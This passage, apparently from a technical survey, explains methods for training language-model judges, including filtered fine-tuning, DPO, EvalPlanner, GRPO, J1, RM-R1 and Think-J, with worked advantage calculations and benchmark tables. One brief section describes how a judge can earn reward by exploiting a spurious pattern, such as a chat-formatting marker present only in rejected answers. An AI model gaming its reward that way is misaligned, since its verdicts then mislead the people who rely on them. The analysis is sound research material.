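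4. The new judge writes the judgements for the next round.

A better judge reaches the right verdict on more pairs, so the training set can grow each round and include harder pairs.

### How many lucky guesses pass the filter

As with the training checks for GenRM-CoT, the filter keeps bad reasoning whenever the verdict is right. Suppose a judge correctly identifies the better answer in half of its training pairs and picks at random in the other half, which gives it an accuracy of 75%. If it judges 1,000 pairs once each, 500 judgements pass because it identified the better answer and about 250 pass by chance, so about a third of the training texts contain reasoning that had nothing to do with the verdict.

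Sampling more judgements per pair makes this worse. If the judge writes 15 judgements of a pair on which it guesses, the chance that all 15 are wrong is $0.5^{15}$, or 1 in 32,768, so almost every pair supplies a judgement that passes. If the method keeps one judgement per pair, half of the training set now comes from guesses. Even a pair that the judge gets wrong 80% of the time has a $1 - 0.8^{15}$, or about 96%, chance of supplying a judgement that passes.

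One remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and keep the pair only if both verdicts are right. With one judgement per order, a guess passes 25% of the time, which cuts the share of guesses in the example from a third to a fifth. This stops working if the judge gets many tries in each order, because it will eventually guess right in both.

### Preference pairs without human labels

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, removed human labels as well. They started from 20,582 instructions that people had given to chatbots and that a language model had classified as reasoning tasks. For each one, Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote an ordinary answer, which counts as the better one. Mixtral then altered the instruction into a closely related one with a different meaning and wrote a good answer to that, which counts as the worse answer to the original instruction.

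If the original instruction asks how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, the altered one might ask for the reverse. A response to the altered instruction can be fluent, well organised and correct, but it answers the wrong question, so the judge has to read the original instruction to reject it. When Wang and colleagues instead asked for a bad answer to the original instruction, the trained judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% when they used altered instructions.

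Pairs can also come from problems with known answers. A model solves each problem several times, and a program sorts the solutions by their final answers. Training on pairs made this way from GSM8K gave a lower overall score (79.3%) than training on pairs from altered instructions, but a slightly higher one on RewardBench's reasoning category (83.0% against 81.6%).

The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It wrote 15 judgements per pair, and Wang and colleagues randomly kept one of the correct ones. They balanced the set so that the better answer appeared equally often in each position. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original Llama model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five.

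The method's name slightly overstates how much Llama learned from its own judgements. Mixtral wrote the judgements for the first round, which produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained. The four rounds on Llama's own judgements added the other 4.4.

The gain also depends on the test. Accuracy on hard chat rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, though many wrong answers in that category respond to a similar but different instruction, as do those in the training pairs. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, position-consistent accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%.

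Wang and colleagues ran the same loop on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 human-labelled examples. Training on human labels gave higher accuracy than training on altered instructions after one round (85.6% against 83.9%) but slightly lower accuracy after four (87.0% against 87.7%), which is good evidence that altered instructions can replace human labels. The results are weaker evidence for writing critiques, because a scalar reward model built from the same Llama model with HelpSteer2 labels scored 88.8%, half a point above the self-taught judge.

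Wang and colleagues didn't try a smaller model, and they note that the starting model must already evaluate reasonably well. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, applied the loop to an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads images as well as text. For descriptions of images, the model changed details such as numbers or colours in one of its own answers to make a worse one. For questions with short answers, it answered many times, and its most common answer counted as the better one. They kept only pairs that the judge got right with the answers shown in both orders. Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, though VL-RewardBench accuracy fell by 3.3 points in the third round.

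### Using the wrong judgements as well

Rejection sampling discards every judgement with the wrong verdict. The judge already writes the remaining text readily, so fine-tuning on it may change little. DPO can also use the wrong judgements, with a correct judgement as the preferred text and a wrong judgement of the same pair of answers as the rejected text. Both come from the same model and discuss the same answers, so they share much of their format and stock phrasing, and training concentrates more on their differences.

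In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and another on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They split each dataset into three parts, one for each training round. In a third version, the model is given a hint about which answer is better, explains why, and trains on the explanation. The table shows accuracy in per cent after three rounds, with a majority vote over 32 judgements.

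| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| DPO on right and wrong judgements | 73.6 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 79.2 |
| Fine-tuning on hinted explanations | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

Fine-tuning on the filtered judgements gained nothing on UltraFeedback, while DPO gained about 6 points there and 5 on RewardBench. Both methods helped on UltraInteract, but DPO helped much more.

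Within the training distribution, writing out its reasoning gave the DPO judge no advantage over simpler judges. On UltraFeedback, a scalar reward model and a direct-verdict judge scored 73–74%, about the same as the DPO judge. On UltraInteract, they scored about 94%, higher than the DPO judge. Outside the training distribution, on RewardBench's reasoning category, the DPO judge trained on UltraInteract scored 87.2%, compared with 70.8% for the direct-verdict judge and below 50% for the scalar model, both also trained on UltraInteract. The untrained model scored 76.6%. On the other categories, the DPO judge scored 3 points lower than the untrained model.

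The vote over 32 judgements accounts for some of this. With a single judgement, the DPO judge trained on UltraFeedback scored 79.2% on RewardBench, barely above the direct-verdict judge's 78.9%.

Training on the hinted explanations worked well on familiar data and badly elsewhere. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these explanations differ too much from what the judge writes without a hint. A model given the verdict may also simply argue for it, which teaches the judge little about how to reach one. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was 20 times as high as for the other versions, which can make a model lose more of its general ability.

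GPT-4's judgements were no better as training data. An 8B judge fine-tuned on them for one round scored 62.9% on UltraFeedback, below the untrained model. Two more rounds of training on its own judgements raised its score to 71.7%. CLoud had shown a similar pattern when its reward head was trained on the larger model's critiques.

A newer experiment also found almost no benefit from filtered fine-tuning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on about 21,800 pairs of short stories, labelled by a 32-billion-parameter reference judge. Filtered fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 60.7%. Distillation from the reasoning of an untrained 32B model reached 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 83.2%.

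Filtered fine-tuning worked for Wang and colleagues, for Lin and colleagues and on UltraInteract, but failed on UltraFeedback and the stories. An 8B model was among both the successes and the failures, so model size doesn't explain the difference, but the kind of answer pair may. Where the method worked, the worse answer usually had a definite fault that correct reasoning could find, such as a wrong solution or a reply to a different question. Readers' preferences between stories are partly a matter of taste, so a judge probably guesses more often there, and its correct guesses pass the filter.

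### Pairs on which every judgement agrees

DPO needs at least one right and one wrong judgement of the same pair. If a judge gets a pair right 95% of the time, all 20 samples will be right 36% of the time, and the pair can't be used. When the judge is guessing, 20 samples are practically never all right. The training data therefore lean towards pairs that are hard for the judge, which is useful, but also towards pairs on which right and wrong judgements differ only by luck.

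Developers have dealt with the pairs that drop out in several ways. To train a comparison judge, *J4R* (2025) sampled 20 judgements per pair from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and, when all 20 agreed, trained the judge to give the verdict without reasoning. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) added a hint to the prompt to push the model towards the missing verdict, so that every pair yielded a contrast. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) avoided many easy pairs from the start by using questions for which GPT-4o had failed to give consistent and correct verdicts.

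All three add a supervised term to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on the preferred judgement and $\alpha$ sets its weight. DPO alone rewards only a wider gap between the two texts. It can achieve this while making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The extra term keeps the preferred text likely.

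*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called DeCert. When all eight sampled judgements of a pair reach the right verdict, DeCert uses the one with the best reasoning as the preferred training example and the one with the worst as the rejected example. Language models score each judgement from 0 to 1 on three qualities: whether its claims are true and follow from one another, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether they support the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product, so one low score counts heavily. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their average is 0.63.

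DeCert made about 10,000 fine-tuning examples and 8,000 DPO pairs from 12,000 human-labelled comparisons. Its developers also trained judges on the same source data filtered by verdict alone. Using quality scores as well as verdicts raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench.

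A consistent gain of 3 to 4 points suggests that lucky or badly reasoned judgements harm a training set filtered only on verdicts. But around 3,000 of the DPO pairs came from cases where all eight verdicts were right, and a filter on verdicts cannot produce pairs from those cases. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more pairs. GPT-4o also wrote three of the eight judgements, so the judges learned partly from text that was not their own.

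### Writing a plan before judging

The prompts in most of these systems list criteria for the judge to consider, such as accuracy, depth and creativity, which suit an essay better than a program. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced EvalPlanner in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. In this system, the judge writes its own evaluation plan for each instruction before it sees the answers, then applies the plan to them step by step and gives a verdict.

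In one example, the task is to extract only the name and type of a French pub called The Phoenix. The plan is to check that the answer has both attributes, that their values are right, and that it contains nothing else. One answer gives just the two attributes, and the other adds the location and price range. The judge faults both for writing "pub" instead of "French pub", then picks the shorter answer because the other includes extra attributes.

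Saha and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and about 22,000 synthetic answer pairs, about 17,600 from the Self-Taught Evaluators data and 4,100 from right and wrong solutions to MATH problems. Whitehouse and colleagues later reused these pairs to train J1. For each instruction, the model wrote five plans and carried out eight evaluations per plan, four in each order of the answers. Each DPO pair matched an evaluation that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict under the same plan and order. Four evaluations yielded at most four pairs, when two were right and two were wrong, so one instruction could supply up to 40.

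Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on correct judgements for 5,000 instructions, followed by DPO on the same instructions. The updated judge then writes new plans and evaluations for the other 17,000, and a second round of DPO uses those. The table compares the result with the untrained models. The scores on the last three benchmarks are position-consistent accuracy, in per cent. FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues built, has 205 pairs of answers in which only one meets all the constraints in the instruction.

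| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | Llama-3.1-70B, EvalPlanner | Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | Llama-3.3-70B, EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |

The smallest gains are on JudgeBench, where the judge has to know or work out the answer to a hard question. A plan can remind the judge to check a fact but can't supply one it doesn't know. With Llama-3.1, accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions fell from 53.9% to 48.1%.

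In ablations, Saha and colleagues trained smaller versions on 2,500 mathematics instructions and tested them on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 84.0%. Training it to output only the verdict gave 86.2%, and supervised fine-tuning on plans and evaluations gave 86.8%. Adding DPO gave 90.5%. Fine-tuning on the reasoning therefore added only 0.6 points over fine-tuning on bare verdicts, and most of the gain came with DPO. It is unclear how much of the DPO gain required written reasoning, because the ablation has no verdict-only judge trained with DPO.

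Training on fresher judgements helped more than training on more of them. One round of DPO gave 92.3% with 5,000 pairs and 92.5% with 22,000. Splitting the 22,000 pairs over two rounds, with the judge trained in the first round writing the judgements for the second, gave 93.9%.

The evidence for planning itself is weaker. Free-form plans scored higher (86.8%) than plans restricted to a list of criteria (83.9%) or a list of questions (84.8%). But none of the ablations removes the plan and keeps the rest of the reasoning, so they don't show whether a separate plan helps.

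### Selene Mini, an 8B judge

EvalPlanner needs a 70B model, but Atla, a company that sells evaluation models, applied DPO to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Atla Selene Mini*, 2025). The training set has 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. In some, the judge chooses between two answers. In others, it gives a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, or a label such as "Yes" or "No".

Atla had a model write critiques for verdicts it was given, rather than sampling them from the judge. The model argued for the correct verdict in one critique and for a wrong verdict in another. For scores, the wrong verdict was two points away from the right one. The correct verdict and its critique became the preferred text, and the wrong verdict and its critique became the rejected text. The critique argued against its assigned verdict in 23.7% of the rejected texts and 0.8% of the preferred ones, and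 a further check removed the inconsistent preferred ones. In 30% of the training pairs, the texts contain only the verdict. The loss combines DPO with the supervised term, at $\alpha = 1$, and training took 16 hours on eight H100 chips.

Training raised the average score across 11 benchmarks from 0.653 to 0.753. This average mixes accuracies with correlations, because three of the benchmarks measure how closely the judge's ratings on a scale correlate with reference ratings. Those three improved the most, from an average of 0.47 to 0.65. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.1% on RewardBench but fell from 73.0% to 68.8% on a benchmark of long answers to questions. Accuracy also rose on expert-labelled data from outside the benchmarks, from 64% to 74% on medical conversations and from 66.4% to 71.7% on financial questions.

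The gain over the base model is large enough to take seriously, even though the company is reporting on its own product. The claim that the product is the best small judge is much weaker. An earlier 8B judge from Salesforce, also trained with DPO from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.750, and some of the scores in that average came from Salesforce's own report.

Selene Mini's critiques resemble the hinted explanations that generalised badly for Mahan and colleagues, yet the judge improved on most unfamiliar tests. Its broader training data could explain the difference, as could the rejected critiques, which give the judge bad arguments to compare with good ones. Atla's published ablations only test which datasets to include and how to filter them. Using a separate reward model to remove low-quality examples from four large datasets helped with some and made little difference with others. No ablation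 removes the critiques or replaces DPO with plain fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the 10-point gain came from the data, the critiques or the training method.

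## Reinforcement learning on the final verdict

DPO trains a judge on a fixed set of judgements, which go out of date as the judge changes. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps writing new judgements while it trains, and each one receives a reward. A program can compute this reward even for tasks whose answers it cannot check, because it only has to compare the judge's verdict with a label. If the task is to write a poem, for example, the program checks whether the judge picked the poem labelled as better.

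The reward depends on the verdict alone, so nobody has to write example critiques or grade the judge's reasoning.

### GRPO on a single pair

Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of one pair and five reach the right verdict. Right verdicts earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

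Each right judgement gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29. Training then makes the text of the five right judgements more likely and the text of the three wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. A judge that is right 90% of the time on a pair gets all eight right 43% of the time, so easy pairs often drop out, as they do in DPO. If only one of the eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so a rare success has a large effect.

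GRPO handles lucky guesses better than filtering on verdicts does. Suppose four of eight judgements come from careful checking and are all right, while the other four are guesses, two of them right. Each of the six right judgements gets an advantage of +0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. The careful judgements get +2.31 in total and the guesses −2.31, so training discourages guessing. Filtered fine-tuning would have trained on the two lucky guesses along with the careful judgements. GRPO has this benefit only if some judgements are better reasoned than others, because when all eight are guesses, the update is noise.

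Two further terms keep each update small. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the judgement. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}},$$

where "clip" limits $\rho$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token in a right judgement more than 20% likelier brings no further gain. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the judge has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

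All the tokens in a judgement share one advantage, so when the verdict is right, any false statements in the judgement become more likely along with the true ones. The judge can also earn the reward by using any pattern that happens to predict the labels. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in a popular preference dataset. In about 30% of the dataset, every rejected answer contained a chat-formatting marker and no accepted answer did. They removed those examples because a judge could have got them all right by looking for the marker.

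### J1 and the comparison with DPO

Whitehouse and colleagues, at Meta, used GRPO to train J1 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on the 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers that Saha and colleagues had made for EvalPlanner. Each pair went into the training batch in both orders, and the judge wrote five judgements for each order. They prompted the judge to set out criteria, compare the answers and, where useful, write a reference answer. By the end of training, most of the pairwise judges wrote around 500 tokens before the verdict.

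EvalPlanner used DPO on the same pairs, so comparing it with J1 comes close to comparing the two training methods. The table shows accuracy in per cent. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a judge is counted as correct only if it gives the right verdict with the two responses in either order.

| Benchmark | 8B, untrained | 8B, EvalPlanner (DPO) | 8B, J1 (GRPO) | 70B, untrained | 70B, EvalPlanner (DPO) | 70B, J1 (GRPO) |
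|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

GRPO's advantage over DPO is mostly larger for the small model. On PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, DPO made the 8B judge slightly worse, while GRPO improved it by 4.5 and 9.7 points respectively. The RewardBench row deserves less weight because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of J1 to keep.

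The 8B judge's gain on PPE Correctness varied by subject. Its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.0% on competition mathematics and from 56.3% to 65.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. On graduate-level science, programming and following precise instructions, it rose by only 1 to 3 points, to between 53% and 54%, where guessing would get 50%. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped mainly where the 8B model could already work out part of the answer.

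Whitehouse and colleagues also varied the rewards and the prompt for the 8B judge. The KL penalty in the table is the $\beta$ term above, and an entropy bonus rewards more varied text.

| Variant of J1-8B | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Penalty for wrong verdicts | 59.1 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
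| Extra reward for correct format | 58.3 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 40.3 | 49.3 |
| Prompt asks for a plan first | 58.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| Scores both answers, no verdict | 59.7 | 85.8 | 72.3 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| No KL penalty | 59.4 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Entropy bonus | 58.9 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 39.4 | 42.4 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that rewarding correct verdicts alone works best, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests that many of these differences are due to chance. If five of eight verdicts are right and a wrong one earns −1 instead of 0, the mean reward becomes 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.97, but the advantages are still +0.77 and −1.29. Under standard GRPO, the penalty should therefore change almost nothing, except perhaps for judgements with no readable verdict. Yet with the penalty, accuracy fell by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval and rose by 2.9 on JudgeBench. Two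 training runs with the same settings might differ by about as much, especially on benchmarks with only 205 and 350 pairs. The results do show that J1 doesn't depend on a particular prompt or reward, and they don't clearly support EvalPlanner's separate planning step.

### Position bias and the pointwise judge

Putting both orders in the batch does not by itself reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. The main version of J1 doesn't use it.

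J1 also trains a pointwise judge, which avoids position bias because it sees only one answer at a time. Training data for such judges are scarce, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score one on its own. J1 therefore uses the pairwise labels. The judge scores each answer in a pair separately, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and earns a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.

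The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly in both orders and the percentage left undecided. A pair counts as undecided if a pairwise judge's verdict flips when the answers swap places, or if a pointwise judge's scores tie.

| Judge | PPE Correctness, right | PPE Correctness, undecided | JudgeBench, right | JudgeBench, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
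| 8B pairwise, EvalPlanner | 37.3 | 25.7 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| 8B pairwise, J1, one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| 8B pairwise, J1, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| 8B pairwise, J1, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| 8B pointwise, untrained | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
| 8B pointwise, J1 | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| 70B pairwise, J1, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
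| 70B pointwise, J1 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 16.6 |

On PPE Correctness, the judge's verdict flipped between orders as often after training on both orders as after training on one random order. The consistency reward reduced flips from 36.8% to 28.7%. It did not improve accuracy in a single order, which was about 58% in both positions with the reward and 58–59% without it.

The pointwise judge looks much better in this table, with 53.8% of pairs right against 43.9% for the pairwise judge. Most of that lead comes from having fewer undecided pairs. Breaking its ties at random would make the pointwise judge right on 53.8 + 9.4/2 = 58.5% of pairs, about the same as the pairwise judge in a single order. On JudgeBench the same calculation gives 61.7%, about 3 points above the pairwise judge with the consistency reward.

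Ties can also seriously weaken a pointwise judge. On PPE Preference, the 70B pointwise judge agreed with the human voters on only 50.6% of pairs, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging the pointwise judge's scores over 32 samples, which breaks most ties, raised its agreement to 65.1%.

### A consistency bonus that cancels out

Raychev and colleagues also tried to reward consistency when they trained their story judges with GRPO, but their bonus had practically no effect. The judge writes eight judgements of each pair of stories in each order. Each correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 1 if most verdicts are correct in both orders.

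GRPO normalises the rewards separately for each order. Let $a_i$ be 1 if judgement $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Within one order, the bonus goes either to all the right judgements or to none of them, so the reward is $r_i = c\,a_i$, where $c$ is 2 with the bonus and 1 without it. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by $c$, so

$$A_i = \frac{c\,a_i - c\,\text{mean}(a)}{c\,\text{std}(a)} = \frac{a_i - \text{mean}(a)}{\text{std}(a)}.$$

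The factor $c$ cancels. With five of eight verdicts right and the bonus added, the rewards are 2 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.97. The advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29. The bonus affects them only through a tiny constant that the software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Raychev and colleagues worked this out themselves and attribute none of their judge's improvement to the bonus.

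J1's consistency reward rewards a correct verdict only if the verdict with the two responses in the opposite order is also correct. Whitehouse and colleagues do not say how they match judgements across the two orders. If each judgement is matched with a single judgement from the other order, two correct judgements of the same prompt can receive different rewards, and normalisation does not remove the difference.

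For example, a judge that favours whichever answer comes first might be correct in 90% of its judgements when the better answer comes first and in 10% when it comes second. With a plain reward for correctness, a correct judgement's advantage is 3.3 higher than an incorrect one's in both orders. With the consistency reward, one-to-one matching and large samples, the average difference falls to 0.35 when the better answer comes first, because only 10% of correct judgements are matched with a correct judgement in the other order. When the better answer comes second, 90% are, and the difference is still 3.1. Training therefore does little to reinforce correct verdicts that position alone would produce, and mainly reinforces correct verdicts in the order where the judge usually fails.

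### Teaching the judge to write before rewarding it

J1 starts reinforcement learning from an ordinary chat model. Other developers first fine-tune the judge on example judgements, so that it already writes useful judgements when reinforcement learning begins.

DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its own principles for each question, such as accuracy or clarity, before it writes critiques. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, chose this design after an experiment with Gemma-2-27B. On RewardBench's hard chat category, the untrained model scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with its own principles. It scored 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep those that had led to the right verdict. The filter used the test's own labels, so the last score is better read as a sign of how much good principles could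 help than as a score a judge could reach in use.

The trained judge can read one answer or several, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Training has two stages:

1. The model samples several judgements of each training example. Liu and colleagues discard the wrong ones, and also drop examples on which every judgement was right, because they are too easy. For hard examples, they add a hint that names the best answer. The judge then trains on the surviving judgements.
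2. In GRPO, a judgement earns 1 if the best answer gets a strictly higher score than every other, and −1 if not. With a single answer, the score has to match the label exactly.

The hinted judgements sometimes gave the known result without any analysis, especially on reasoning questions. Removing hinted judgements from the first stage lowered the average score over four sets of test questions by 0.8 points, whereas removing the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4. Training the judge without principles lowered the final average from 69.9 to 67.5.

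For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on judgements written by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a judgement for each of about 8,700 pairs and got roughly a quarter of the verdicts wrong. OpenAI's o3 then rewrote those judgements, given the correct verdicts. After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the judge with GRPO on another 64,000 pairs. They prompt the judge to decide first whether the task is chat or reasoning. It writes weighted criteria for a chat task, while for a reasoning task it solves the problem itself and then checks the answers against its solution.

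Chen and colleagues added these elements one at a time to the 32B model. On RewardBench, the untrained model scored 85.8%. GRPO with a plain prompt raised the score to 89.5%. Asking the model for criteria or a solution raised it to 90.1%, and sorting tasks into the two types raised it to 90.8%. Fine-tuning on the teachers' judgements before GRPO brought it to 91.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, though GRPO with the plain prompt accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The fine-tuning also made training steadier. In a 14B model trained without it, the reward fell sharply near the end of the run.

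One example in the RM-R1 paper compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the teachers' texts preferred a bare list because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose the other answer, partly because the list included "vision loss", which it called atypical. Vision loss is a known complication of the disease, so RM-R1 reached the labelled verdict partly for a bad reason. GRPO would have reinforced that reason along with the rest of the text.

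In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) prepared their judge with far fewer examples. They took 10,000 preference pairs, kept those a judge got wrong at least once in three tries, and removed near-duplicates and doubtful labels. DeepSeek-R1 wrote judgements for the remaining 707. R1 produces long reasoning followed by a short explanation, and Huang and colleagues kept only the explanation.

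After GRPO on HelpSteer2 preferences, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 84.1% on RewardBench if it had first trained on the short explanations, 78.7% if it had first trained on R1's full reasoning, and 80.8% without either. Longer reasoning did help RM-R1. When Chen and colleagues raised the output limit of a 14B judge from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and testing, its accuracy rose. That judge came from a model already trained on R1's long reasoning, which may be hard for an 8B chat model to learn from 707 examples.

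All three projects tested the two stages separately. The figures below are for RewardBench, except DeepSeek-GRM's, which are averages over RewardBench, both parts of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of 49 everyday scenarios.

| Judge | Before either stage | Example judgements only | GRPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 66.1 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
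| Think-J, Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 84.1 |

Either stage alone produces much of the gain. GRPO alone does better than fine-tuning alone for two of the judges and about as well for the third. Fine-tuning before GRPO adds 0.6 to 3.3 points over GRPO alone, and adds the most for the smallest model.

Think-J also has an offline version, which replaces GRPO with DPO plus a supervised term. A second model, trained on the same 707 examples, receives a verdict and writes a judgement supporting it. When the judge is right, this model writes a judgement supporting the wrong verdict, which becomes the rejected text. When the judge is wrong, it writes one supporting the right verdict, which becomes the preferred text. The offline version reached 83.2% with Llama-3-8B and 83.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 84.1% and 85.3% for GRPO. This gap between DPO and GRPO is smaller than the gap between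 EvalPlanner and J1 at 8B on most tests.

The advantage of these judges over simpler ones varies with the base model and the test. Think-J beat a scalar reward model trained on the same HelpSteer2 data by 8 points with Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.2 with Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-GRM's average was 1.3 points higher than that of a scalar model with the same base, but it scored lower on PPE Correctness (59.8% against 66.7%). RM-R1 beat a direct-verdict judge trained on the same data by 0.5 points on RewardBench (91.4% against 90.9%), 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB.

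### Rewards for more than the verdict

A reward of 1 or 0 treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used a more detailed reward to train judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which score two answers from 1 to 10. The training data contain GPT-4's scores for each answer. A judgement's reward is the sum of four parts:

- Format: 1 for correct formatting, and a penalty of 0.5 or 1 for errors.
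- Order: 2 if the judge ranks the answers as GPT-4 did, and −1.5 if not.
- Closeness: 1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two scores are off by at most 2 points in total.
- Confidence: 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

If GPT-4 scored the two answers 4 and 8, a judge that gives the same scores receives a reward of 4.2. Scores of 3 and 9 receive 3.8, 7 and 8 receive 3.0, and 8 and 4 receive −0.5. The judge can therefore learn from a pair even when all its samples rank the answers correctly, which it couldn't do with a reward of 1 or 0. But it learns to copy GPT-4's scale as well as its preferences.

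Chen and colleagues tested the judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 human-labeled comparisons, including ties. They report F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. The 7B model scored 59.8 untrained, 68.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 75.1 after GRPO. Without the closeness and confidence rewards, GRPO reached 70.4. Much of that difference comes from ties, which make up about 10% of the test. With ties excluded, the two rewards added only 1 point. A small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens lowered F1 to 71.3.

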